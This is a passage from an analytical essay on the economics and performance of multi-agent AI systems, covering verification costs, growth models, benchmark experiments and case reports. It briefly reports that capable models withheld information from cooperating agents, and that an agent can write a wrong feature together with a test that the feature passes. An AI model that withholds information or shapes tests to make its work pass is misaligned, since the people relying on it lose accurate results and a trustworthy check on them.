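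In *Genie Lessons*, the programmer Kent Beck describes a similar experience with a tool that uses one agent to coordinate, one to write code and one to verify it. He wanted more readable code for a data structure, but ended up tracking which agent was doing what and wondering when to interrupt. The company that makes the tool sponsored the session, so the complaint didn't serve his sponsor's interests, but it is one person's account of one session. Beck thinks the software should have kept track of the agents for him, so part of the burden may disappear as tools improve.

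Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the idea to a whole economy. They give each task two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

cost of verifying = wage × feedback time / experience

where the wage and the experience belong to the expert who checks, and the feedback time is how long a mistake takes to show. For a programming error that a compiler catches, this is milliseconds, and for a venture capital investment it is years. Counting the whole wait as a cost may seem odd when the checking itself takes an hour. The authors' reason is that whoever approves the work remains responsible until the outcome is known. This assumption does a lot of the work in their theory, because it makes almost any task with slow feedback too expensive to verify.

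Using a more experienced engineer lowers the cost of checking only if the time saved outweighs the higher wage. Suppose a junior engineer at $50 an hour needs four hours to check a change, and a senior engineer at $150 an hour needs one. The check costs $200 with the junior engineer and $150 with the senior one. But if agents make good checkers so scarce that the senior engineer's wage rises to $250 an hour, her check costs $50 more than the junior engineer's.

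In the theory, an agent's work adds to useful output only when the agent is cheaper than a person and verifying its work fits the budget. More computing helps make agents cheaper but does little to lower the cost of verification. The supply of people who can check the work may even shrink, because agents now take over the routine tasks that teach junior staff to judge work, and the decisions of senior staff become training data for systems that replace them.

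Companies may use agents even when they lack enough people to check the work. Catalini and colleagues expect many to skip the checks, especially when someone else would bear the consequences of a failure. Recorded output could then rise very fast while useful output lagged behind, an outcome they call a "Hollow Economy". This would make a productivity explosion harder to detect, since faulty work counts as output until someone discovers the fault. The paper is theoretical and presents no data, and its pessimistic conclusion depends on the assumption that human checking can improve only slowly. It also proposes ways to speed up that improvement, including tools that let experts see what an agent did and simulated practice for people who can no longer learn on the job.

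### When agents can check each other

Agents could do the checking too. If they could approve work as reliably as the engineer, her three minutes would no longer limit the size of the group, and it could grow until it reached another limit.

Adding agents works best where checking the work is much easier than doing it. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples, because someone can confirm the answer without understanding how the AI found it. A simple program can check every step of a formal proof, however many agents wrote it. A person still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted to prove.

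Software is a harder case. A test suite can check thousands of changes an hour with almost no human effort, but it only shows that a program does what the tests require. An agent that misunderstood the request can write the wrong feature and a test that the feature passes. Tests also can't show whether the user wants the work, which may depend on information the user never wrote down.

When no such test exists, a second agent has to use its judgement, and its mistakes may resemble the first agent's. Suppose agents produce 1,000 pieces of work, of which 100 are faulty. Every copy of the model overlooks the faults in 30 of these, and each checker finds 90 per cent of the other 70. One checker leaves 37 faulty pieces, a second reduces that to about 31, and adding more cannot bring it below 30. The shared blind spot is dangerous because approval from ten checkers looks like strong evidence that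 a piece is sound. Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence, and warn that measured verification can seem stable while actual quality falls.

People can also check a sample. If an engineer picks 300 pieces at random from 100,000 and finds no faults, she can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the whole batch are faulty. The time she spends checking then hardly depends on how much the agents produce. Sampling would avoid the limit for work like labelling photographs or translating product descriptions, where a few errors do little harm, but not for a banking system in which one overlooked fault could let a thief in. Whether verification remains a bottleneck therefore depends heavily on the kind of work, and the kinds where it disappears first may not be the ones that matter most to the economy.

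### From one sector to the whole economy

Suppose agents overcome all these limits in software, and the sector produces ten times as much with the same people. Suppose also that software is 10 per cent of the economy's output and the supply of everything else stays the same. The effect on total output depends on how easily software can replace other inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when inputs are useful mainly in combination.

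A common assumption is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which the elasticity of substitution is 1. Total output is then proportional to software raised to the power 0.1, multiplied by everything else raised to the power 0.9. If software increases tenfold and everything else stays the same, total output rises by 26 per cent, because 10 to the power 0.1 is about 1.26.

If software and the other inputs are strong complements, with an elasticity of 0.5, the gain is smaller. When software output rises by a factor x, total output is multiplied by

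1 / (0.9 + 0.1/x)

For x = 10, the formula gives about 1.10, a gain of 10 per cent. It is Amdahl's law again, with software as the parallelisable share, the other 90 per cent of the economy as the serial share, and x in place of the number of agents.

| Rise in software output | Gain in total output, elasticity 1 | Gain, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 26% | 9.9% |
| 100 times | 58% | 11.0% |
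| 1,000 times | 100% | 11.1% |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 11.1% |

In a hospital, for example, ten times as much scheduling software might cut waiting times only a little, because the number of nurses and beds stays the same. Software also becomes so cheap that its share of spending falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, so further improvements to it matter less and less.

These figures leave out some gains. If programmers could move to other work and do it equally well, the gain at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 15 per cent instead of 10, with a ceiling of 23 per cent. Better software could also speed up research in other fields, or in AI itself, which would raise output in the other 90 per cent of the economy. Without such effects, even an explosion in software would not produce one in the whole economy. A tenfold rise over two years would add about 12 per cent a year to total output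 under the Cobb-Douglas assumption, but only for those two years. To double total output, a tenfold gain would have to cover 30 per cent of the economy at an elasticity of 1, or 56 per cent at 0.5.

### What happens if AI can do every job

Bottlenecks of this kind exist only while some work still needs people. The models with the largest gains remove that condition.

The earlier figure of 3.8 percentage points comes from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND study that compares two extreme futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps human workers and researchers. In Agent World, AI agents can replace both, and their number grows with investment in computing. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions. Growth averaged 2.0 per cent a year in Tool World and 5.8 per cent in Agent World, and by 2045 Agent World's economy was on average 3.55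 times as large.

A few extreme runs pull that average up a lot. The median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6 per cent, which over twenty years gives an economy only about 65 per cent larger than Tool World's. In about 2 per cent of runs, Agent World did slightly worse than Tool World because agents were inefficient and computing was scarce. The most important assumption was the number of agents a unit of computing can support. Sytsma's range for it runs from 0.00001 to 0.01, a factor of a thousand.

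Sytsma describes the results as an upper bound. The model treats agents in production as perfect substitutes for people, each equivalent to between one and ten workers, and assumes that they are safe and the transition is painless. It also adds up their work without subtracting anything for coordination or checking, except that research may get somewhat harder or easier as agents take it over. The study therefore helps estimate what replacing people could be worth, but it can't show whether groups of agents would coordinate well enough to do it.

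In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) looks further ahead to an economy where AI can do any work a person can, given enough computing. He divides work into bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, such as live performance or hospitality, which doesn't. He proves that AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too, and that output then grows at the same rate as computing.

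If the supply of computing grows while the number of people stays fixed, essential work that only people do becomes ever scarcer compared with everything else, until it is worth using computing to do it. Wages stay above zero because a worker still saves the computing that a machine would need for the same job. But wages stop rising with output, so labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero.

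Growth is faster if AI also does science. If ideas get harder to find at a rate β, output grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of computing. Restrepo concludes that this need not produce a growth explosion, by which he means growth that keeps accelerating, because growth in computing would have to keep accelerating too. But output per human hour could easily double within five years in the economy he models, which is another standard for an explosion. If computing grew by 10 per cent a year and β were 2, output would grow by 15 per cent a year, which is just enough to meet that standard.

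World computing capacity has grown faster than that. On the figures Restrepo cites, it rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 per cent a year. His "computing" has to include the energy and machines needed for physical work, however, and those have never grown at anything like that rate. (Restrepo discloses that he sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.)

He also argues that the transition would be smooth if AI methods arrived before there was enough computing to use them widely. AI would then take over tasks gradually, and wages would follow a continuous path. If computing were plentiful and automation were limited by a lack of new methods, companies would adopt each new method immediately, and employment in the affected tasks would drop at once. Better coordination among agents would be a new method in this sense, so whether it caused a jump would depend partly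 on how many chips were available to run the agents.

The economist Tom Cunningham makes a more direct case for an explosion in his unfinished draft *Taking AGI Literally*. He supposes that AI can do every task, including physical ones through robots, and that the United States has 100 million human-equivalent AIs, doubling in number every year. Once they far outnumber human workers, the effective labour force also doubles every year. In a Cobb-Douglas economy where labour has a two-thirds share, this alone raises output by 59 per cent a year. (The draft puts this first step at a third, but two to the power of two thirds is 1.59.) The extra output pays for more machines and buildings, and soon the economy is roughly doubling each year until it runs short of land, energy or minerals.

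Cunningham argues that output could grow rapidly even if companies adopt new technology slowly. Suppose potential output doubles every year for five years, reaching 32 times its starting level, and the economy closes only 3.5 per cent of the gap between actual and potential output each year. By the fifth year, 3.5 per cent of the gap is more than the entire original output. He also argues that bottlenecks can't limit AI that does everything, because if some essential task still needs a person, that kind of AI hasn't arrived.

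This is correct, but it turns the disagreement into one about timing. An AI system that can do 90 per cent of tasks is very different from one that can do all of them, and verification could easily be part of the last 10 per cent. Cunningham also assumes that the supply of computing doubles each year. Under the same assumption, the economy in Restrepo's model would grow at least as fast.

The weak-link formula illustrates how growth might look on the way to full automation. With an elasticity of 0.5, if AI can supply unlimited amounts of a share s of all work and the rest stays fixed, total output is 1/(1 − s) times its original level. If s rises by 2 percentage points a year, output grows by 25 per cent in the first ten years, or 2.3 per cent a year, which is hardly different from the long-run American trend. Output reaches double its original level after 25 years and five times after 40.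 It then doubles again in the next five years, as the automated share goes from 80 to 90 per cent. The explosion comes late, even though the pace of automation is constant, because each further percentage point removes a larger fraction of the human work that remains.

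## Controlled experiments: groups of agents against one agent

Researchers have begun to measure how much agents gain or lose by working together, which can't be worked out from theory. They give the same tasks to single agents and to groups, and the results depend heavily on the task. On similar budgets, small groups did 81 per cent better than one agent at financial research and 70 per cent worse at a planning game.

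### Why both sides need the same budget

Suppose an agent answers 30 per cent of a set of hard questions correctly. Three copies of it each try every question, and a checker picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. If the copies succeed independently, at least one of them is right on 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, of the questions. The group has more than doubled the score without exchanging any messages. But one agent that made three independent attempts at each question, with the same checker, would also have scored 66 per cent. An equal-compute comparison would give the single agent those extra attempts, or more time to think.

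The best-known result in favour of groups, the 90.2 per cent gain of Claude Research, doesn't come from a comparison of this kind. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that the lead agent ran Claude Opus 4 and its helpers ran Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model, while the single agent ran Opus 4. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, a list of large American firms. The group divided the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

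According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. The estimate that the group used 3.75 times as many tokens as one agent comes from these figures, and the ratio on the test itself may have been different. The company believes that its groups work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in performance. This correlation doesn't prove that one agent with the same token budget would have matched the group. Anthropic also found that switching from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did, so a single better model may eventually do some of what now takes a group.

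Researchers at Stanford compared groups of agents with single agents given the same amount of computing. They concluded that the apparent advantage of groups comes largely from using more computing, with some important exceptions, according to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*.

A group of agents that beats a single agent only by spending more can still be worth using. Suppose a single agent costs $1 a question and gets 40 per cent right, a group costs $3.75 and gets 76 per cent right, and an analyst redoes each failure at a cost of $100. Including the analyst's time, the single agent costs $61 a question and the group about $28. These figures are invented, but computing is often cheap compared with human time, so even an inefficient group can greatly raise output per human hour. The group may also finish sooner, and a single agent can't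 always use a larger budget, because its context window fills up. An equal-compute test shows whether coordination itself improves results, which is what the idea of a coordination threshold depends on.

### Gains and losses on six benchmarks

The most detailed experiment of this kind is in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, so the two titles count as one piece of evidence.

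Kim and colleagues tested nine models from three companies: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro; and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Each model worked alone and in the paper's four kinds of group: independent copies, workers under an orchestrator, peers, and the hybrid. Each group had three working agents, plus an orchestrator if the design called for one. Testing nine models in five arrangements on four benchmarks gave 180 configurations. Anthropic had withdrawn Sonnet 3.7 by the time the team added two more benchmarks, so the eight remaining models contributed another 80, for a total of 260.

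The table gives the average results for the single agent and two of the groups. The changes are relative, so a rise of 80.8 per cent on the finance test means the success rate went from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

| Benchmark | Typical task | One agent's success rate | Change with independent copies | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Research for a junior analyst | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
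| WorkBench | Email, calendar and other office jobs | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many websites | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real programs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | Administering a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |

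Groups of peers did best on two of the benchmarks, with gains of 5.6 per cent on WorkBench and 9.2 per cent on BrowseComp-Plus. With this budget and these models, replacing one agent with a group lowered performance by an average of 0.3 per cent across all benchmarks and all four kinds of group.

The agents' logs help explain the extremes. To make a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts it. An orchestrator split this into three jobs for three agents: researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting. Only the third job was necessary, since the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. The group used up its budget on messages about a task with hardly any steps. In the finance test, a single agent worked through news and company filings in sequence and covered little ground. In the group, different agents studied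 regulatory news, filings and the effect on operations without waiting for each other, and the orchestrator combined their findings.

The experiment's evidence is weakest on software, the focus of most hopes for a productivity explosion. On SWE-bench Verified, the closest of the six benchmarks to a software engineer's work, all four kinds of group did worse than one agent. The hybrid had the smallest loss, 2.1 per cent. But each configuration attempted only 20 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the margin of error on a single configuration was about 20 percentage points either way, so losses of 2 or 3 per cent are hard to tell from no loss.

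It is also unclear whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues say they gave every system the same budget of reasoning tokens, on average 4,800 per attempt. Yet they also report that the single agent had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as the group with an orchestrator, though their overall success rates were almost the same. Both statements can be true only if the groups used about three times as many tokens in total, perhaps for messages that the matched budget didn't cover. The comparison would then have favoured the groups, making their losses more striking and the gain of 80.8 per cent less impressive.

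### When one agent is already good

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to lower performance on tasks where the single agent already succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. They attribute this to coordination overhead, which stays the same while the room for improvement shrinks. On the two benchmarks added later, the rule correctly predicted whether groups would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94 per cent). It is still far from exact. On WorkBench, the single agent was well above the threshold, yet peers still gained a little. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent was well below it, yet the orchestrator made performance much worse.

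The statistical evidence for the threshold is weaker than it looks. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar, so they provide much less evidence than 260 independent observations would. The effect that represents the threshold is an interaction in which each added agent helps less when the single agent's score is higher. Once the researchers accounted for the similarity within benchmarks, this interaction was no longer significant (its p-value rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual cutoff of 0.05). The paper reports that its finding survives the correction with a p-value of 0.004, but that p-value is for a different effect, the tendency of groups to do better on benchmarks where one agent also does better. The abstract of the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes the threshold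 as a practical rule for choosing a system rather than a universal principle, which seems right.

If the rule holds even roughly, better models will make groups unnecessary for more and more of today's tasks. Groups may still be useful, though, because people can give better models harder work. An agent that fixes 90 per cent of small faults by itself may still fail at most attempts to rewrite a whole program, and a group could help with that harder task.

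Kim and colleagues also tried to predict the success rate of each configuration from features of the model, the task and the group. Their formula accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A much simpler formula, which includes only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounts for 36 per cent, so detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated add very little. The full formula picked the best arrangement in 87 per cent of cases on familiar benchmarks, but for three newer models it wrongly predicted each time that the hybrid would perform best.

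Performance rose roughly in a straight line as the models' general ability rose, with no sign of the acceleration that should have appeared if gains came suddenly at a coordination threshold within this range of models. But nearly all the groups had three workers, so the experiment could easily have missed a threshold that matters only for larger groups.

### How mistakes spread

Kim and colleagues report that independent copies of an agent amplify errors 17.2 times, and a group with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, from the agents' logs, of the extra computation that failures in the group cause. They are not ratios of failed tasks, which differ much less. Over the six benchmarks, independent copies failed on 63 per cent of tasks and the single agent on about 53 per cent, a ratio of roughly 1.2. For the group with an orchestrator, the ratio is almost exactly 1.

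The independent copies were also at a disadvantage because the program that combined their work simply joined the outputs, without voting or comparing answers. Kim and colleagues chose this design to isolate the effect of running agents in parallel, but it let any copy's mistakes pass straight into the combined output. A vote among the three would probably have removed some of these mistakes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about systems that run many copies and choose the best answer.

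An orchestrator seems to catch some kinds of mistake. The share of errors in which an agent overlooked something it had already established was between 15.8 and 25.2 per cent for the single agent and 8.3 per cent with an orchestrator. More communication brought new mistakes, such as misread messages and conflicts over who should do what. Their rate was 1.8 per cent with an orchestrator, 3.2 per cent among peers and 12.4 per cent in the hybrid, which has both kinds of communication. An orchestrator that checks the work can therefore be worth having, at least for accuracy, but also adding channels between peers appears to do more harm than good.

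### From two agents to a hundred

Most of these comparisons involve three or four agents, but a swarm may have thousands. There is less evidence on larger groups, and so far it mostly shows performance rising and then falling as groups grow, which is what Gunther's formula predicts.

Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine agents with two models. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, groups of peers peaked at a smaller size, and groups with an orchestrator gained less and less beyond five. A turn is one round in which an agent reasons and responds. The total number of turns grew with the number of agents to the power of about 1.7, so doubling a group more than tripled the turns. The fitted curve gives 157 turns for ten agents, compared with about 7 for one.

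They conclude from this that there is a hard ceiling of three or four agents when the budget is fixed. Larger groups do need more turns, which leaves fewer tokens for each, but the ceiling depends on the size of the budget. Sharing 4,800 tokens among 157 turns leaves about 30 tokens per turn, hardly enough for two sentences. With a hundred times the budget, each turn would have about 3,000 tokens, and ten agents might manage well.

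Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, also found that performance rises and then falls as agents are added. They tested groups of one to eight agents on exam questions, using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The agents took turns writing messages for three rounds, each reading all the earlier messages before writing, and the first agent wrote the final answer. The number of tokens processed therefore grows with the square of the group size. Four agents write 12 messages, which requires 66 readings of earlier messages. Eight agents write 24 messages, which requires 276 readings, about four times as many.

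The smaller models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did not benefit from working in groups. The larger ones often improved up to a point and then got worse, with the steepest losses on logic and abstract algebra. To rule out conversation length alone as the cause, Li and colleagues padded every conversation with neutral text to the same length. In abstract algebra, Qwen's accuracy still rose from 61 per cent with two agents to 73 per cent with four, then fell to 65 per cent with eight. But the researchers used only 17 questions per subject and repeated each test three times, so these percentages correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. Similar curves in several subjects make the pattern more believable, but the exact peak could easily be due to chance.

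Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the largest groups, of up to 100 agents, in *SILO-BENCH*. The test divides the data equally among the agents, so none of them can work out the answer alone. In the simplest tasks, such as finding the largest of many numbers, each agent can summarise its own share and send the summary to another agent. In tasks of medium difficulty, such as computing a running total, an agent needs information mainly from its neighbours. In the hardest, such as sorting all the numbers, any agent may need information from any other. The researchers ran 30 tasks with six group sizes, three models (DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B) and three ways of communicating, or 1,620 runs in total.

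They then compared the groups with one agent that had all the data, and measured the loss as a share of that agent's success rate. If the single agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time and a group 30 per cent, the loss is 50 per cent. With GPT-OSS-120B, groups of two agents lost between 15 and 49 per cent, depending on the kind of task. With 50 agents, the loss on the two harder kinds was between 80 and 100 per cent. DeepSeek, the best of the three models, succeeded in only 37 per cent of cases overall. On the hardest tasks, no group of 50 or more agents succeeded. On the simplest, DeepSeek's success rate stayed above 40 per cent even with 100 agents.

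DeepSeek's answers to the simplest tasks scored 88 per cent for partial correctness, but only 62 per cent were fully right. Liu and colleagues infer that agents often had the information they needed but failed to combine it. If so, a model that reasons better about the messages it receives would help more than faster messages or a better message format.

Silo-Bench puts groups at a disadvantage in several ways. The single agent saw all the data, so the test measures the loss from dividing information and can't show how a group would do on data too large for one agent to read. Every agent also had to give the full answer, whereas a company would need only one of them to know it. Each agent received the same amount of data whatever the group size, so 50 agents faced a larger problem than two did. The losses at two agents are perhaps the most worrying, because neither crowding nor the size of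 the problem can explain them.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the best group size at about eight agents. Wu, Liang and Hu had groups of 1 to 32 agents build eight small web applications, using a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Tokens used per agent were usually lowest near eight agents. But this is a poor measure of efficiency, because adding agents that do almost nothing would lower the average. The total tokens used to build each application kept rising with the size of the group, so one agent used the fewest. Without a measure of quality at each size, we can't conclude that eight agents were better than one.

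### Whether better organisation removes the losses

Some losses disappear when the agents get better instructions. In Anthropic's early system, the lead agent gave its helpers vague orders, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One helper then studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The engineers had the lead agent give each helper an objective, a format for its answer and clear limits to its task. They also set rules for group size: one agent for a simple fact, two to four for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. The lead agent still waited for a whole batch of helpers to finish before continuing, so one slow search could hold up everything.

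Instructions help less when an agent fails to pass on what a colleague needs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studies groups in which agents lose nothing by helping and every agent is told to maximise the group's revenue. It reports that OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. The researchers automated one side of the communication between agents to separate a lack of skill from a failure to cooperate. They found that several of the more capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it.

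An explicit procedure for communicating roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked skill, and a small reward for sharing helped the ones that had been withholding. Both remedies are easy to apply, which is fairly encouraging for people who expect better coordination. But coordination may not improve automatically with each new model, since the more capable of the eight models tested did not reliably cooperate better.

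Software is harder to divide than a set of searches because the agents change the same program. *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that two coding agents together did worse than one. As in Silo-Bench, the problem appears as soon as there is a second agent, so limiting the size of the group would not prevent it.

Wu and colleagues tried to avoid such losses by adapting Brooks's recommendation to organise programmers like a surgical team, with specialists around one person in charge. Their coordinator divides the job, decides the order of the parts and passes on results. Specialists contact each other directly only when one part depends on another, which keeps the number of connections low. On five web applications, the team completed 85.7 per cent of the required functions, compared with 82.0 per cent for the single-agent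 baseline, Claude Code. Both used about 7,400 tokens per application, so they were compared at nearly equal compute.

The team scored higher on three of the five applications, the same on one and very slightly lower on the other. With so few applications, the difference of 3.7 points could be chance. The team was also slower, averaging 215 seconds against 160 for the single agent, although one slow application accounts for most of the gap. Good organisation may therefore let a small group match one agent, which most groups in these experiments failed to do. But the design would also need to work as teams grow, which Wu and colleagues did not test. Having fewer connections should help a team of 50 far more than a team of five.

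Mixing different models is another possible remedy, since copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixtures on BrowseComp-Plus. With an orchestrator, mixed groups scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than groups made up only of the stronger model. When the agents worked as peers, mixed groups scored 2 points higher, and the researchers credit most of that gain to the stronger model in the mixture. But most of the mixtures combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, so the experiment hardly tested whether combining equally good models with different weaknesses helps.

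### Which tasks gain from a group

The clearest pattern is that groups gain when each agent's part remains correct whatever the others do. An agent can read one company's filings without knowing what another agent found in a different company's, but in PlanCraft every move changes what the next one should be. Kim and colleagues give the finance test and PlanCraft nearly the same complexity score, 0.407 and 0.419 on a scale from 0 to 1, but groups had their largest gain on the finance test and their largest loss on PlanCraft. Whether a task can be split into independent parts therefore matters more than how complex it is.

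Existing products reflect this. Epoch AI points out that xAI's Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents on the same question, and that Claude Research gives its agents separate questions. The agents in these two products don't disturb each other's work. Agents in Claude Code can, because they may edit the same program. Anthropic also found that most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on in parallel than research does.

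Having several context windows also helps more as the amount of material grows. The single agent's success rate is a rough guide to whether a group will do better, for the reasons given earlier.

The number of tools a task involves is a less reliable sign of whether a group will help. Kim and colleagues found that groups have more trouble with tasks that involve many tools, because each agent has too little of the budget left to use them well. But Anthropic lists work with many complex tools among the things its groups do best. Neither claim is strong evidence, because Kim and colleagues' result is not statistically significant after the correction for clustering, and Anthropic gives no figures.

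Software projects fall somewhere between the finance test and PlanCraft, depending on the program. Making ten separate corrections to ten parts of a program resembles financial research. Changing how the whole program stores its data is more like PlanCraft, since almost everything else depends on that storage. An engineer can make a project more like the finance test by deciding beforehand how the parts connect, but that work is serial and often difficult.

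### Older models, short tasks and untrained teams

The main objection to these experiments is that they test outdated agents on small tasks. Li and colleagues used models from 2024. The newest models that Kim and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3, date from the end of 2025, and companies have released several stronger generations since. Results from the older models may be a poor guide to how groups of agents perform in late 2026.

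Results from the three newer models give some support to the optimists. Kim and colleagues ran these models only on BrowseComp-Plus, mainly to check their formula, but the averages are easy to compare with those of the original nine.

| Arrangement on BrowseComp-Plus | Average change, nine original models | Average change, three newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | +0.2% | +22% |
| Peers | +9.2% | +20% |
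| Independent copies | −35% | −3% |

Relative to one agent, all three arrangements did better with the newer models, the opposite of what the journal article's title suggests. One possible explanation is that the newer models coordinate better. Another is that the two Gemini models were unusually weak on their own, with success rates of 36 and 34 per cent, against 45 per cent for GPT-5.2. The best group had a success rate of 48 to 50 per cent with each model, a relative gain of only 7 per cent for GPT-5.2 but about 40 per cent for the Gemini models. Three models on one benchmark are too few to show which explanation is right, but the results are a good reason not to treat the average of −0.3 per cent as permanent.

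The length of the tasks matters at least as much. A question in the finance test takes an expert between 15 and 30 minutes, while the work that people hope to give to swarms takes weeks. Claude Research saves its plan in case the lead agent's context exceeds 200,000 tokens. A test with a budget of 4,800 tokens, about 2 per cent of that, gives a group no chance to benefit from having several context windows. Longer tasks would probably give groups that chance, but they would also give agents more time to build on each other's mistakes and make conflicting changes to a program. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

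These experiments mostly took models trained to work alone and prompted them to cooperate, so some of the losses may come from inexperience at working together. Ho and Denain of Epoch AI expect training to remove many of these losses, although Brown's account of how easily such training gets stuck suggests that this won't be quick. The most informative experiment would compare a group led by a model trained to direct helpers, such as the models behind Moonshot AI's Kimi agent swarm, with a single agent that had as much training for solo work and the same total budget. It would use projects that last for days and, as in the test that Imas and colleagues propose, repeat the comparison with increasingly large groups and each new generation of models. If a coordination threshold exists, the total output of the larger groups should rise much faster from one generation to the next than the output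 of the single agent.

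## Case reports: what large groups of agents have built or solved

Most controlled experiments gave a handful of agents a short task. Much larger groups have spent days or weeks on a single project, and outsiders know about these projects mainly from the people who ran them. The table lists five from 2026. (A compiler is a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run, and a port is a translation of a program into another language.)

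| Project | Agents at once | Duration | Computing cost | State of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas Town, a tool for managing coding agents | 20–30 | Under three weeks old at launch | Two paid Claude accounts, soon three | Works, but loses and repeats some jobs |
| Cursor's web browser | Up to about 2,000 | About a week | Trillions of tokens | Displays real pages, without JavaScript |
| Anthropic's C compiler | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Builds Linux, with some help from another compiler |
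| Port of Bun to Rust | About 64 | 11 days | About $165,000 | In everyday use |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof | About 10,000 | 88 hours | "Millions of dollars" | Passed a computer check; experts still reading it in September |

### Gas Town and the eight stages

Gas Town is Steve Yegge's system for running many copies of Claude Code. Yegge (2026), in *Welcome to Gas Town*, claims that one person can use 20 to 30 agents with it, productively and for long periods. He also describes eight stages that he thinks programmers go through:

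1. The programmer uses no AI, or only code completion and an occasional question to a chatbot.
2. A coding agent in the editor asks permission before it uses a tool.
3. The agent stops asking permission.
4. The agent fills most of the screen, and the programmer looks at code mainly to see what changed.
5. The programmer runs one agent from the command line and may not read its changes.
6. Three to five agents run in parallel.
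7. Ten or more agents run in parallel, and the programmer manages them by hand.
8. The programmer builds an orchestrator to manage them.

Yegge's scale places programmers in stages by how many agents they run and how closely they watch them. He recommends Gas Town only to people at stage 7 or above, or to very brave ones at stage 6. The scale doesn't measure output, so someone at stage 8 could produce less than someone at stage 5.

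In Gas Town, the user talks mostly to an agent called the Mayor, which hands out jobs. Temporary workers write the changes, and an agent called the Refinery merges them one at a time. Other agents look for workers that have stalled. Claude Code often waits for input even when it has work to do, so the software prompts each worker within about five minutes.

Yegge acknowledges that his agents fix some bugs two or three times, lose other fixes, and misplace designs that somebody then has to redo. He thinks this waste hardly matters when so much work gets done, but his evidence is mainly how fast the work feels to him. He has never looked at the code. He later admitted that he had used Gas Town only to build Gas Town itself, so there is little finished output to judge it by.

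One of his examples is weaker than it sounds. He says Gas Town easily solves the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. That takes over a million moves, but he had only run the 10-disc version, which takes about a thousand. Each move also depends on the one before, so the puzzle tests whether agents can keep going for a long time, and a large group has no advantage.

The user's job in Gas Town is to invent features, design them and write plans, and the agents work through the plans as fast as the user can supply them. This fits Maggie Appleton's view that design and planning become the bottleneck once coding is fast.

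### Dividing up a browser and a compiler

Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool, ran much larger groups, but its first attempts failed, as Lin describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. The agents began as equals that claimed tasks in a shared file. Only one agent could change the file at a time, so twenty agents spent most of their time waiting and got through as much work as two or three. Some agents crashed while they had the file locked. Cursor then removed the lock and blocked a write only if another agent had just changed the file. This was more reliable, but the agents picked small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts.

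The version that worked had a hierarchy. Planners studied the program and created tasks, workers each did one task without talking to other workers, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. Cursor also tried an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because it delayed the other agents.

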